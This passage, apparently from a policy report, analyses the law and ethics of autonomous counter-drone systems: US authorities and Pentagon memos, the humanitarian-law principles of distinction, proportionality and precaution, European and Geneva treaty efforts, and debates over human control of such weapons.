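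The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security have similar powers. State and local police had none until December 2025, when Congress passed the Safer Skies Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act allows state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies to stop drones that threaten places such as prisons, large public events and critical infrastructure. Officers must first complete federal training and may use only equipment on a federal list.

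These laws give permission to people, but do not address whether an officer who switches on an autonomous system has personally used force each time it later engages a drone. "Reasonable force" may also be hard to judge if nobody looked at the particular drone. A court would probably have to ask whether switching the system on in that place was reasonable, given how often it was likely to be wrong.

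Directive 3000.09 applies only within the Pentagon. If a police force bought the same interceptor as an Army base, neither the directive's standard of human judgement nor its senior review would apply to the police. The federal equipment list could fill part of this gap if the agencies that maintain it considered how a system selects its targets as well as whether it works.

On 8 December 2025, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, signed new guidance for military sites that replaced about ten older memoranda. According to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, commanders may now act beyond an installation's fence, and unauthorised surveillance can count as a threat. Commanders are to judge each threat by the totality of the circumstances, and may consider every kind of counter-drone system. The department avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to give them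 flexibility. Commanders had 60 days to write procedures for their own installations.

The official summary does not mention autonomous engagement. If a base has a rule about who approves each shot, it is probably in those local procedures or in the rules of engagement, which armed forces seldom publish. The wider definition of a threat also lets a base act against more drones. Many of the additional drones will belong to careless hobbyists, because filming a sunset near a base can look much like surveillance of the base.

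On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone equipment into use faster. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that it requires officials to treat delays in approving requests as operational risks. Its other provisions concern paperwork:

- **Denials:** an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to JIATF-401, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.
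- **Time limits:** legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the necessary information. If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.
- **Interim approvals:** operators can start using a system before the full documentation is complete if tests indicate a low or manageable risk.
- **Repeat reviews:** the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

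According to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memorandum does not change the rules on operational use, including those under section 130i, or authorise anyone to compromise public safety. It therefore neither permits nor forbids autonomous engagement. But it could affect which systems reach a base and how thoroughly testers have examined them. The ban on repeat reviews is sensible if two bases are alike, but if one has much busier airspace, the safeguard works only if reviewers treat that difference as a material change. Officials also have an incentive to approve equipment, because they must explain any denial in writing to the task force that wants it fielded.

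A corrected copy of the guidance followed on 5 November. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), the changes concern lawyers' roles. The new version removes references to a deputy general counsel who was to coordinate legal support and help with fielding reviews. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through JIATF-401's own legal adviser. Officials still face pressure to move quickly, and the corrected copy instructs them to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

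### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Different rules apply in an armed conflict, and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the main ones. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The protocol defines an attack as violence in defence as well as offence, so a base that shoots at an incoming drone has to follow these rules.

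The principle of distinction requires a defender to direct attacks only at military objectives. An enemy's attack drone is clearly a military objective, and nobody is aboard to be hurt. But it can be hard to tell whether a track is an attack drone, a journalist's quadcopter or a medical helicopter. The law sets no minimum probability. The test is whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, would have concluded that the target was military. An honest and reasonable mistake is therefore not automatically a violation. But a commander who knew that only 17% of flagged tracks were hostile would find it very hard to justify engaging them all.

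People and objects are generally treated as civilian when their status is in doubt. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has told commanders to presume civilian status unless the available information indicates otherwise. The "weapons free" status reverses that presumption. The two can be consistent over a front where no civilian aircraft fly, because a drone's location there is evidence that it is military, but a drone's location over a city is not.

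Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Debris in a street, stray shells and a jammed ambulance radio may count as civilian harm, but the loss of the enemy drone does not. A defender might lawfully accept a risk from debris to stop a drone heading for a barracks, but not to stop one that is only taking pictures.

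The earlier engage-or-hold formula combines these two tests in a way the law does not. It counts hitting a harmless object as one harm among others, so protecting a valuable enough fuel store can outweigh a substantial chance that the target is an airliner. Under humanitarian law, the fuel store's value matters to proportionality but does not make a probable civilian aircraft a lawful target. A designer could reflect this by requiring a minimum probability that the object is a lawful target, however much damage it threatens.

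Precaution requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. For a counter-drone crew, this could mean checking a flight list, using a net instead of an explosive charge, or calling an interceptor back. What is feasible depends on the time and information available. A crew with 12 seconds to decide may have no time for a telephone call, but that does not excuse a commander who had a month to connect the flight list to the console and did not.

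Under pre-authorised engagement, nearly all these duties fall on the person who sets the limits, because the law binds people and states rather than machines. That person has to foresee what might enter the airspace and make sure that either the system can recognise it or someone can stop the system in time.

Humanitarian law also has little to do with the most common mistake in recent cases, which is shooting down a friendly fighter by accident. It protects civilians and others outside the fighting, so military investigators normally handle these mistakes. In peacetime, when an airliner is most likely to be nearby, aviation law, criminal law and human rights law apply instead.

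### Europe, NATO and the Geneva talks

European policies use similarly flexible terms. The British armed forces work to a standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. Wider British policy describes meaningful human control achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's AI principles, which it revised in July 2024, call for appropriate levels of judgement and care and for clear human responsibility. None of these phrases by itself requires a person to approve each target. For example, some Royal Navy ships carry Phalanx guns, which can engage targets automatically.

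States have discussed a common rule in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017. It decides by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. Its latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible instrument, which might or might not be a treaty, in time for the convention's Review Conference in November 2026.

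The drafts that the group's chair circulated in 2024 and 2025 describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that identifies or selects a target and engages it without human intervention in those tasks, which is similar to the definition in Directive 3000.09. The drafts would require states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Possible measures include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to begin negotiations on the basis of the draft.

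The officer in the earlier example who gave a 20-minute permission around a fuel store would already be applying most of those limits. The drafts are less clear about whether they cover such a system. The word "lethal" could exclude a weapon intended only for uncrewed aircraft, even though the same weapon could kill a helicopter crew. Text from an expert group is also not binding until states turn it into a treaty and join that treaty.

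### Is equipment the easiest case?

Letting software decide to use force is probably easiest to justify in defence against drones. Shooting down the right drone kills nobody aboard. The defenders usually stay in one place, so they can learn what normally flies there and warn others to keep away. The attacker chooses the moment, and holding fire can lead to deaths, as it did at Tower 22. The Pentagon's exemption follows similar reasoning, since it covers only force used against equipment, in local defence, to stop attacks that come too fast or in too large a number for people to handle.

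The argument assumes that the target really is equipment. But software acts on a label, which can be wrong about whether anyone is aboard, as it was for the Tornado in 2003. Restricting a system to "equipment" therefore limits what it is supposed to attack, but how well this protects people depends on the classifier's error rate. A separate objection is that debris can injure people even when the label is right.

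Supporters can reply that people decided to fire in many of the worst cases, including the Vincennes and Flight PS752, and that a well-tested machine might have done better. This is a fair argument against treating human approval as a guarantee. The disagreement depends largely on the airspace and on whether the person approving has information the software lacks and time to use it.

Companies that supply the Pentagon also disagree about reliability. In early 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, refused contract changes that would have removed limits on using its models in fully autonomous weapons. NDTV reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough. The Pentagon then took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. The dispute was not about counter-drone systems, whose classifiers are often much smaller programs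 that testers can examine for one narrow task.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. Other autonomous weapons would have to meet rules that preserve human control. Such a treaty could allow a counter-drone system, but campaigners worry that armed forces used to letting machines choose which drones to attack may find it easier to let them target vehicles, and eventually the people inside them.

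The history of Phalanx is some evidence against that worry, because navies have used automatic guns against missiles since around 1980 and this has not obviously led them to use such guns against people. But a Phalanx is heavy, expensive and fixed to a ship or a trailer, whereas interceptor drones are cheap and mobile, and their makers can change what they recognise with a software update. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if a previously reviewed weapon's targets change substantially, and it bars commanders from using an exempt weapon outside the exemption without approval. Those rules bind only the American armed forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite them.

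Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law and assists victims of war, has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow others provided they attack only objects that are military by nature, operate for a limited time and in a limited area where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and are supervised so that a person can intervene in time.

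A ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea can meet those conditions. A base at the front might meet them if it has kept civilian aircraft away and can track its own drones. An explosive interceptor at a city site would not meet them, however good its classifier, because civilians live underneath and civilian aircraft pass every day. The Red Cross position and the Pentagon's exemption are most likely to diverge over veto control during a saturation attack. If one operator can check only six of 20 tracks in time, the Pentagon can still call the weapon operator-supervised, but nobody can intervene before it fires at the other 14.
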